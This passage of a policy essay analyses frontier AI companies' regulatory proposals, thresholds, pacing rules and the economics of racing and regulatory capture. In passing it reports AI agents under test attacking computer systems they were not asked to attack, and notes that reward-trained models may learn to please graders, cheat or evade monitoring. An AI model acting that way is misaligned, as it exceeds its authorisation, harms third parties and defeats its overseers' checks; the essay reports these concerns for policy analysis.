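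Anthropic had its own reasons to fear an agency with too much discretion. Quartz reported that the US government had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The same government would have held any broad power to block models. Some of the proposed limits, such as treating equally capable models alike and letting companies appeal quickly to a court, would protect any developer from an official with a grudge. Barring the agency from using its own judgement would also protect developers, but it would make the public's safety depend on evaluators the developers hire.

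### Which companies the threshold would cover

The June 2026 framework would apply to a developer that meets two conditions. It must build models that take more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) to train. It must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue | AI research spending | Covered? |
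|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, a well-funded new laboratory | 3×10^25 | $200 million | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Firm B, a smaller developer | 2×10^25 | $300 million | $400 million | No |
| Firm C, which customises other companies' models | 10^23 | $10 billion | Any amount | No |

Firm A passes the compute test and earns too little to pass the revenue test, but the rule covers it because of its research spending. The spending test covers laboratories that raise billions from investors before they have many customers. Firm B also passes the compute test, with a model trained on twice the required amount, but the rule doesn't cover it because its revenue and research spending are both too low. Its model might be as able to help someone make a weapon as a covered model of the same size. Anthropic accepts this gap to spare smaller companies. The gap would matter more if Firm B published its model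 for anyone to download, because nobody could withdraw it.

Firm C is a very large business, but it uses only a hundredth of the compute. It might adapt another company's model for law firms or hospitals. The developer of the original model would probably be covered, so somebody would have tested it, though not with Firm C's changes. The answer also assumes that only Firm C's own training counts. Firm C would be covered if a regulator added the compute used to train the original model. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether that compute counts.

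Anthropic raised the revenue threshold fivefold between its 2025 and 2026 proposals and added the compute test. Firm B, with $300 million in revenue, would have had to publish its safety practices under the 2025 proposal but would have no duties under the 2026 one. Anthropic was therefore asking for heavier rules that applied to fewer firms. Exempting small companies from heavy rules is reasonable, but Anthropic could have kept the light rules for them in its proposal.

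As algorithms improve, the compute threshold will also miss models that it would cover today. If algorithms keep doubling in efficiency every year, the rate Amodei gave the Senate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need an eighth as much in three years, about 1.25×10^24, and would fall well below the threshold despite having the same abilities. Anthropic recognised this and proposed that the agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggested that a threshold based on what models can do might eventually replace the one based on compute.

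### Paying the inspector

Hassabis and Altman published their plans within about five weeks of Amodei's. Hassabis proposed a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, modelled on the regulator of American stockbrokers. Axios reported that the body's pre-release reviews of models would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling in the American market. While reviews were voluntary, a company that refused one would suffer only some damage to its reputation. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". This wide approval may mean that the companies agree, or that a voluntary review poses little threat to any of them.

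The main objection is that the companies would pay their own inspector. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the bonds they were selling, and a bank that disliked a grade could go to another agency. Many risky bonds received the top grade. Hassabis's plan avoids part of this problem because there would be only one inspector, so a company could not switch to another. But the stockbrokers' regulator collects fees from roughly three thousand firms, while only a handful build frontier AI. Each would pay a large share of the new body's budget, so it would find it hard to offend any of them.

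Anthropic's framework is more exposed to the objection, because each developer would choose its own evaluator. The company acknowledges this danger, which it calls "evaluator shopping". It suggests remedies such as a common fund to pay the evaluators, government ratings of their rigour, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators to developers in the most serious cases. Evaluators would also have to declare their financial ties to AI companies, and might have to wait before taking a job at one. These measures would help a great deal if legislators made them compulsory, but most are only options in the framework. Anthropic says a government agency should ideally be able to do the evaluations itself.

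Altman proposed an American-led international forum comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and to markets. OpenAI had already suggested an IAEA for superintelligence in May 2023, in an essay that Altman wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

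The proposed penalty, withholding AI models, is stronger than anything the IAEA can impose, since that agency can report a country to the United Nations Security Council but cannot punish it. The penalty would hurt a country whose businesses depend on American models, but it would do little to China, which builds its own. Inspection would be harder than it is for uranium, which inspectors can weigh and seal, because anyone who obtains a copy of a model's files can run it wherever there are enough chips.

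OpenAI had published a longer plan for domestic rules in June, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank in California, found that OpenAI's plan described federal preemption in the most detail and said far less about how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessing. The institute concluded that policymakers would have to build much of what the plan needed to work. If Congress adopted the most detailed parts first, state laws could lose their force before anything had replaced them.

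### Slowing the use of AI to build AI

The proposals up to July 2026 dealt mostly with whether a particular model was safe. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole field was improving too quickly. He said AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also cited an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

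Amodei had rejected the idea of a pause in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for one. He asked, "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not plan or deceive well enough to show researchers what a dangerous system would be like, and he compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, models misbehaved in ways that researchers could study and try to correct, and he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

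Amodei proposed three steps: every frontier company would accept embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a slower pace, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He noted that some forms of cooperation between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. He still opposed a complete halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

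His essay of 30 November turned part of this plan into five principles for a law. Developers would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or began using one internally. The government or licensed testers would examine the models, and developers would have to accept embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's training, internal use or sale through a defined procedure that would guard against secret or arbitrary decisions. These principles are stricter than the June framework, which dealt mainly with models that companies had already deployed. They also fit the new danger better, since a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it.

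The fourth principle would require a company that had built a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could make it much longer. Amodei wanted to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without people intervening or understanding the process. He would still allow some uses of AI in AI research, because companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. The fifth principle, as Stanton reported it, is a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

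The wait would probably delay AI progress by less than Amodei wanted. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a mathematical model of how AI might speed up its own development, built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Eli Lifland works. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, roughly a third of the shorter delay that Amodei had hoped for in September.

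The reason is that research continues during the wait. Suppose a company finishes a new model in March but may not use it for research until May. Its researchers keep using the model they finished in December, which is only slightly worse, so they lose the difference between the two models for two months. This loss accumulates over several generations, which is why a 60-day rule can delay the final result by more than 60 days. These figures are uncertain because both come from one model of a process that nobody has seen completed, and Lifland's are the middle values of wide ranges.

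Because the rule would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", companies could also weaken it by making ten modest upgrades instead of one large one. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small. Somebody would need to watch which models a company's researchers used each day, so the speed limit would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators in the third principle. Lifland supported the wait but wanted a longer one, along with caps on how much computing power companies may spend on AI research. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributed partly to pressure from investors.

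By November Amodei had also written that companies should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed every AI safety law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In the same passage he wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

### Limiting how capable AI becomes

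Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay. Laboratories would agree on the limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. They were meant as checkpoints, because OpenAI still considered it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

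OpenAI suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure eight days earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of a text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model remains about that prediction. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely options, so a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

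OpenAI measures its models' loss, or prediction error, on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in loss can therefore accompany a large change in what a model can do, so anyone setting a limit would have to choose it very precisely.

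Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI said only that the first limit should depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes called the company's post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, since OpenAI had published data that its competitors usually keep secret, but the limit cannot restrain anyone until someone sets its level and checks that laboratories obey it.

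Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining. Developers then put a model through reinforcement learning, in which they reward good answers, and this can make it far better at science and programming without changing its loss. Kaplan showed this by comparing the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures.

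| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

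Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure by changing the mix of training text or the format of the test, which would move the score without a matching change in ability. His most serious objection was that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. A model trained with rewards may learn to please whoever is grading it, or to cheat. Each laboratory also tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies are improving but cannot tell which is ahead.

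These criticisms are strong against a limit based on loss alone. Kaplan described Pachocki's proposal as one based on "loss and other measurements", so the two men may be closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan preferred to combine measures of general capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports similar figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Companies would produce these numbers about themselves too. To address this, Kaplan proposed having outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which neither of OpenAI's posts had proposed.

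### How the positions moved

The table sets out the main proposals in order, including Amodei's testimony for comparison.

| Company | Date | What it asked for | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | A licensing agency | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Licences for powerful models and their data centres | Yes |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Tests that models must pass before release | Yes |
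| Anthropic | October 2024 and July 2025 | Disclosure of safety practices and test results | No |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Light federal rules without approval before release | No |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Tests, outside evaluators and fines | Yes, but mainly after a violation and perhaps only through a court |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | An industry-funded standards body | Not at first, but possibly later |
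| OpenAI | July 2026 | An international forum to certify countries and companies | Indirectly, through access to markets |
| Anthropic | 30 November 2026 | Five principles, including a 60- to 90-day wait | Yes, including training and internal use |
| OpenAI | 30 November 2026 | Agreed limits on capability | OpenAI did not say |

OpenAI's position changed the most. It first asked for licences, then for light rules, and later for international certification and limits on capability. In September 2026, before the last of these changes, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The later proposals sound as ambitious as the first but give a government less definite power. Google preferred existing agencies in 2023, but by 2026 it wanted a new body that it would help fund. Microsoft asked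 for licences in 2023, and three years later its chief executive praised Hassabis's voluntary reviews.

Anthropic asked for lighter rules after 2023, and then for heavier ones than before. Amodei says it asked for lighter rules because people then knew so little about the risks, and writes that disclosure "felt like all that was possible". His explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with his call in July 2023 for compulsory tests by 2025 or 2026. He also wrote in June 2026 that other companies were coming round to positions Anthropic had held for years. This was fair about disclosure, but OpenAI had been first to ask that governments have the power to block models, which Anthropic left out of its proposals in 2024 and 2025.

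The government's own behaviour may explain some of the change in 2026. Axios counted two occasions that summer when the government intervened to restrict or delay frontier models, one involving Anthropic and the other OpenAI. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on the basis of "unspecified criteria". A law with published tests and a right of appeal may suit a company better than the unpredictable veto it already faces, whatever its chief executive believes about the dangers of AI.

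## The argument that no company can slow down alone

The companies attribute these requests to competition. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the July 2026 petition, states that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI progress. More than 1,200 employees had signed it when Fortune (2026) reported on it, including Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

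According to this argument, safety work puts a company at a disadvantage. A company that spends two extra months testing a model sells it two months later, and the chips it uses for safety research cannot also train the next model. Rivals gain from the delay because customers, staff and investors can move to whoever has the best model. But if a careless company's model helps someone make a biological weapon, everyone suffers, including the customers of its careful competitors. Each company therefore keeps most of the gain from hurrying and bears only part of the risk, so it may want a rule for all companies that it would not follow alone.

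Amodei also argued in his November essay, in a passage that Stanton quotes, that even if most frontier companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. This would be true even without competitive pressure, since one company might be careless for its own reasons. The argument applies best to disasters that a single company can cause, such as losing control of a model.

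### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to race. The numbers below are invented and represent how well each company does, counting its profits and its own share of any damage.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 8 each | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | 4 each |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by being careful and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by being careful and 4 by racing. Racing is better by 2 whatever B does, which makes it A's dominant strategy. B reasons the same way, so both companies race and each gets 4 instead of the 8 it would get if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the AI companies.

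The two companies could promise each other to be careful, but each would still gain 2 by breaking its promise. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, but the economist Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that even this accord may raise antitrust concerns, since the companies that signed it will meet regularly to set safety standards.

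Now suppose a law imposes a penalty of 5 on any company that races, and the regulator always catches it. Racing yields 5 instead of 10 against a careful rival, and −1 instead of 4 against another racer. Being careful still yields 8 and 2, so it is now the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies choose it, neither incurs the penalty, and each gets 8 instead of the 4 it got without the law. A completely selfish company could therefore sincerely ask for this law.

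The law deters racing only if the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds the 2 that a company gains by racing. With a penalty of 5, the chance of being caught must be more than 40 percent. With a penalty of 20, just over 10 percent would be enough. But if the market grew tenfold and the penalty stayed at 5, a company would gain 20 by racing, and the law would not deter it even if the regulator caught every offence. This is a good argument for fines that rise with revenue, and for embedded evaluators, who make detection more likely.

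### What the formal models add

Researchers have studied more realistic versions of this game since 2016, when Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which developers choose how much safety to give up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that in their model, cutting safety improves a developer's chance of winning but encourages its competitors to cut theirs too. The winner's best level of safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led players to develop unsafely.

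*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when enough firms compete, they race to build AGI even though each expects to be worse off, on average, for reaching it.

In Gan's model of how much one company could achieve alone, three companies divide their computing power between serving customers, improving their models and safety research. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on research would extend this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent. If only one company adopted the limit, its two rivals would reduce the share of computing power they use to improve their models from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. One company's restraint therefore achieves, in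 the model, about 27 percent of what the common limit would.

The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race as fast as the scenario assumed. These figures are therefore not forecasts. If the starting risk is 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The comparison between one company acting and all of them acting is more useful than the percentages themselves. It suggests that acting alone does some good, so it supports a weaker version of the argument against slowing down alone than the companies often make.

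*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the usual account leaves out the danger of racing to the company that races. Suppose this danger lowers the reward for racing against a careful rival from 10 to 7, and the other numbers stay the same. A company now does best by being careful if its rival is careful (8 rather than 7) and by racing if its rival races (4 rather than 2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies are careful and one in which both race.

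In the essay's model, a builder with no competitor wins W if its AI is safe and loses D if there is a disaster. Building is worse than doing nothing when the probability of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if D equals W, and 10 percent if D is nine times W. Above the threshold, the race is a stag hunt, a game in which each company does best to be careful if the others are too. Each company then mainly needs to know that the others are being careful, so inspection matters more than punishment.

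Some of what the companies' leaders say fits the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said he would prefer that, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, quotes the exchange. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would do best to keep going even if it knew its rivals would pause. It would also have good reason to hide this, so the answers are weak evidence.

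In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two profit-seeking firms could slow down without any government. In their model, safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it puts both at risk. The firms race when the risk is low, but restraint can last when it is high because a disaster would end both firms' profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on how soon each firm would notice the other speeding up. If a firm can hide its progress for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. The economists suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay in detection. A law that only made progress visible might therefore be enough in some cases. But the economists warn in their earlier paper that quicker detection can backfire, because each firm may wait for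 the other to stop first.

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) shows that companies would want a common rule only under certain conditions. If ignoring safety doubles the speed of development, its formulas give three ranges:

| Chance that unsafe development ends in disaster | What the developers do | What would be best for them as a group |
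|---|---|---|
| Above 83 percent | Take precautions | Taking precautions |
| 50 to 83 percent | Mostly ignore safety | Taking precautions |
| Below 50 percent | Mostly ignore safety | Ignoring safety |

A rule would make the developers better off only in the middle range of risk. At lower risks the public might still want one, since people would suffer from a disaster without sharing the profits, but the developers would have no selfish reason to ask. The exact percentages depend on a very simplified model. Still, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) was right to call it an open question whether competition in AI would produce a collective-action problem, and how bad it would be.

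### A competitor the law does not reach

Suppose a third company, in a country where the law does not apply, joins the original game. A careful company gets 2 whenever any competitor races, and each company gets 4 if all three race. The law still keeps the two companies it covers careful, because each prefers 2 to the −1 it would get by racing and paying the penalty. But they would get 4 each without the law, so they no longer have a reason to ask for it. The public still faces one company that races.

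The China objection can turn the case for a common rule into a case against any rule. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the claim that a nation must abandon safety oversight to win the AI race, and accuses companies and governments of using that claim to justify dismantling rules. Altman used a similar claim in 2025 to oppose government approval of new models.

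Formal work gives the objection some support. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Delaying the use of new AI models for research, much like the wait Amodei proposes, makes the leader safer but raises the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. The delay slows the leader late in the process, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up.

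One reply is that the rules burden companies too little to matter. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the most discussed American bills focus on a few duties for the biggest companies, such as publishing the document that sets out what a model may do. This is a good defence of disclosure laws, but not of a long wait between models.

Anthropic relies mainly on export controls. In the toy game, controls weaken the foreign racer. If the racer has too few chips to take much business, a careful company might keep 7 instead of 2. The two regulated companies would then prefer the law again, as they would whenever being careful left each with more than 4. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. In November Amodei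 also asked for action against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

Gan's figures support the emphasis on chips. The follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, but only 4.4 months if the two have equal computing power. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that the restrictions imposed since 2022 have not locked in America's advantage. By contrast, *America First* asks whether the United States could slow down without China's agreement, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. But even on Gan's figures, a complete halt would use up the American lead within a year.

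An international agreement would bring the foreign company under the rule, but it would have to last. In Gan's model, both countries pause while their computing power keeps growing, so the later a country cheats, the faster it can catch up. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. As the other country's time to respond shrinks, preventing cheating requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. These figures depend on assumptions about what each country stands to gain.

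Export controls and an agreement can also conflict. Controls give the leading country more time to respond to cheating, but an agreement depends on the cooperation of the country the controls are meant to hold back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how American policy shifted from preventing AI misuse in general to slowing China. Chinese officials may reasonably wonder whether a safety agreement would serve the same purpose.

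### Knowledge, certainty and legitimacy

A company may also want regulation for public-spirited reasons unrelated to competition, because developers see some dangers first. In April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, which it had not released, had found security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. Amodei wrote in June that even the policies governments were adopting were at least a year behind the technology. A company that knows of a danger before the public does should warn people, even if the warning sounds like lobbying. But outsiders often cannot check such warnings, as with Anthropic's 2023 biology study.

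A law can also give companies certainty. They commit billions of dollars to data centres years in advance, and a known test is easier to plan for than an emergency ban after an accident. The public benefits too, because safety researchers can prepare for a standard they know is coming.

The argument from legitimacy is that a few chief executives should not decide how much risk everyone else must accept. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that government rules, unlike voluntary measures, can coerce people who doubt the risks, and that "there is some chance they are right". Voters can remove a legislator who makes that judgement badly, but not the head of Anthropic. Amodei concluded that rules should be as simple and light as possible, and Lawfare observed that the essay limits government intervention to market failures such as collective-action problems. But if legitimacy is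 the reason for involving governments, the public is entitled to choose much stricter rules, including the halt that Amodei opposes.

### Two objections to the companies

One criticism of the July petition was that a company asking for help slowing down could simply stop, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. VandeHei and Allen report that even some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely.

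AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises the usual answer, that if careful developers leave, "the reckless ones will get there first". In September Amodei said, much as he had in his Senate testimony, that authoritarian powers would build AI instead. In November he added that Anthropic reduces the total risk by developing safety methods that others can copy, and that it would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would persuade him, so outsiders cannot hold him to this.

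Gan's model supports the objection more strongly than the companies usually admit. With two racing companies instead of three, the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent, because each has less reason to hurry. However, in the model, all companies are equally careful. If the company that left had been much more careful than its competitors, and those competitors hired its staff and won its customers, the risk could rise. The answer therefore depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, which its own statements cannot establish.

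The other objection is that these companies helped to start the race. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that they are racing towards AI that improves itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

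In his November essay, Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in trying to balance the two. He defends this approach as a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. This is plausible, but it is his own account of his rivals' motives. Nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic, so nobody can check whether its good influence outweighs the acceleration.

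Even if the accusation is fair, it doesn't show that regulation is a bad idea, because companies that helped create a danger may still be right that it needs regulating. The accusation is a better reason not to let those companies design the rules.

### What this explanation predicts

If competition stops these companies from being more careful, they should support rules that bind themselves as well as their rivals, and keep supporting them once legislators start writing a bill. A company should accept rules that would change its own plans, since a law that only requires what it already does would not relieve the pressure on it. It should also want inspectors who could catch its own violations, because without them it cannot trust its rivals to show restraint.

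A company that cares about the danger should take some steps that put it at a disadvantage even without a law, because restraint by one company reduces the risk a little and may reassure the others. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research is a small example. But if the argument is right, these steps will be limited, so a company's failure to give up its lead does not refute it. A company that called for binding rules in public while working to weaken the bills that contained them would be stronger evidence against the argument.

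## The argument that regulation helps the companies that ask for it

A company may also ask for regulation because it expects to profit from it. Decades before frontier AI existed, economists studied industries such as oil refining and trucking and worked out how this can happen.

### How an industry can profit from a rule

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually want the regulation they get, which is "designed and operated primarily" for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may seek from the government's power to coerce, which no company has: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, and measures that weaken substitutes for its product. Butter producers, for instance, would like the government to suppress margarine.

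Stigler also explained that a powerful industry often prefers barriers to competition over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that want a share of it. When he wrote, limits on oil imports were costing American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new firm.

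He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. The limits were stricter in states where the average rail journey was short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway, although a truck of a given weight does the same damage to the road in both cases.

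People now call this regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes quickly, the industry knows more than its regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all these conditions. Licences could keep out new AI companies, and limits on open-weight models would weaken a free substitute for the models Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

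Stigler thought politics limits what an industry can obtain. Small firms have more influence over legislators than one would expect from their market share, so they tend to get favourable treatment. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used, and the largest received 3.8 percent. An exemption for small companies in an AI bill therefore does not prove that the large companies backing the bill have no commercial motive, since they may have accepted the exemption to get a law passed.

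### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that costs a company money can still help that company if it costs competitors more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive its rivals out of business. Predatory pricing is expensive and its reward is uncertain. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain immediately, even if the rivals survive, because they sell less or charge more. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

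In their model, a dominant firm gains if the market price rises by more than its own average cost. For example, if a rule adds $10 per unit to small firms' costs and $1 per unit to the dominant firm's, and the price rises by $6, the dominant firm earns $5 more per unit. But if customers can easily do without the product and the price rises by only 50 cents, the dominant firm earns 50 cents less per unit. A free open-weight model would also hold prices down, so an AI company that hoped to profit from regulation would want the rules to cover open models.

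Most of the costs in the AI proposals are fixed. A developer pays about the same to write a safety framework whether it has a thousand customers or ten million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. A fixed cost does not make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so a small firm that can pay it has little reason to raise its prices. The dominant firm benefits mainly if the cost forces small firms to close or discourages new ones from starting.

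### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics but found that many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

He based his explanation on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competitors. Regulators were content too, because a simple rule that applies to everyone is easy to enforce and gives them few chances to make mistakes. Uniform rules are also the most likely to impose the same fixed cost on large and small firms.

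In AI, the Baptists would include Russell and Bengio, the academics who testified beside Amodei in 2023. Anthropic is harder to place, because it makes the moral argument and might also profit. The Baptists can be right under this theory, since alcohol does harm people. But if a bootlegger supports the same law, a Baptist should check whether the law will reduce drinking or only change who sells the alcohol.

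### What a $10 million rule costs

Suppose obeying a new AI law costs every developer $10 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of revenue, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

| Annual revenue | Cost without an exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
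| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

As a share of revenue, the smallest company's burden would be 1,000 times the largest company's without the exemption. The exemption limits the cost to 2 percent of revenue for any covered company, which is still 100 times the largest company's burden. A company earning $499 million would also face a $10 million bill if it grew slightly, so it might sell itself to a larger rival instead.

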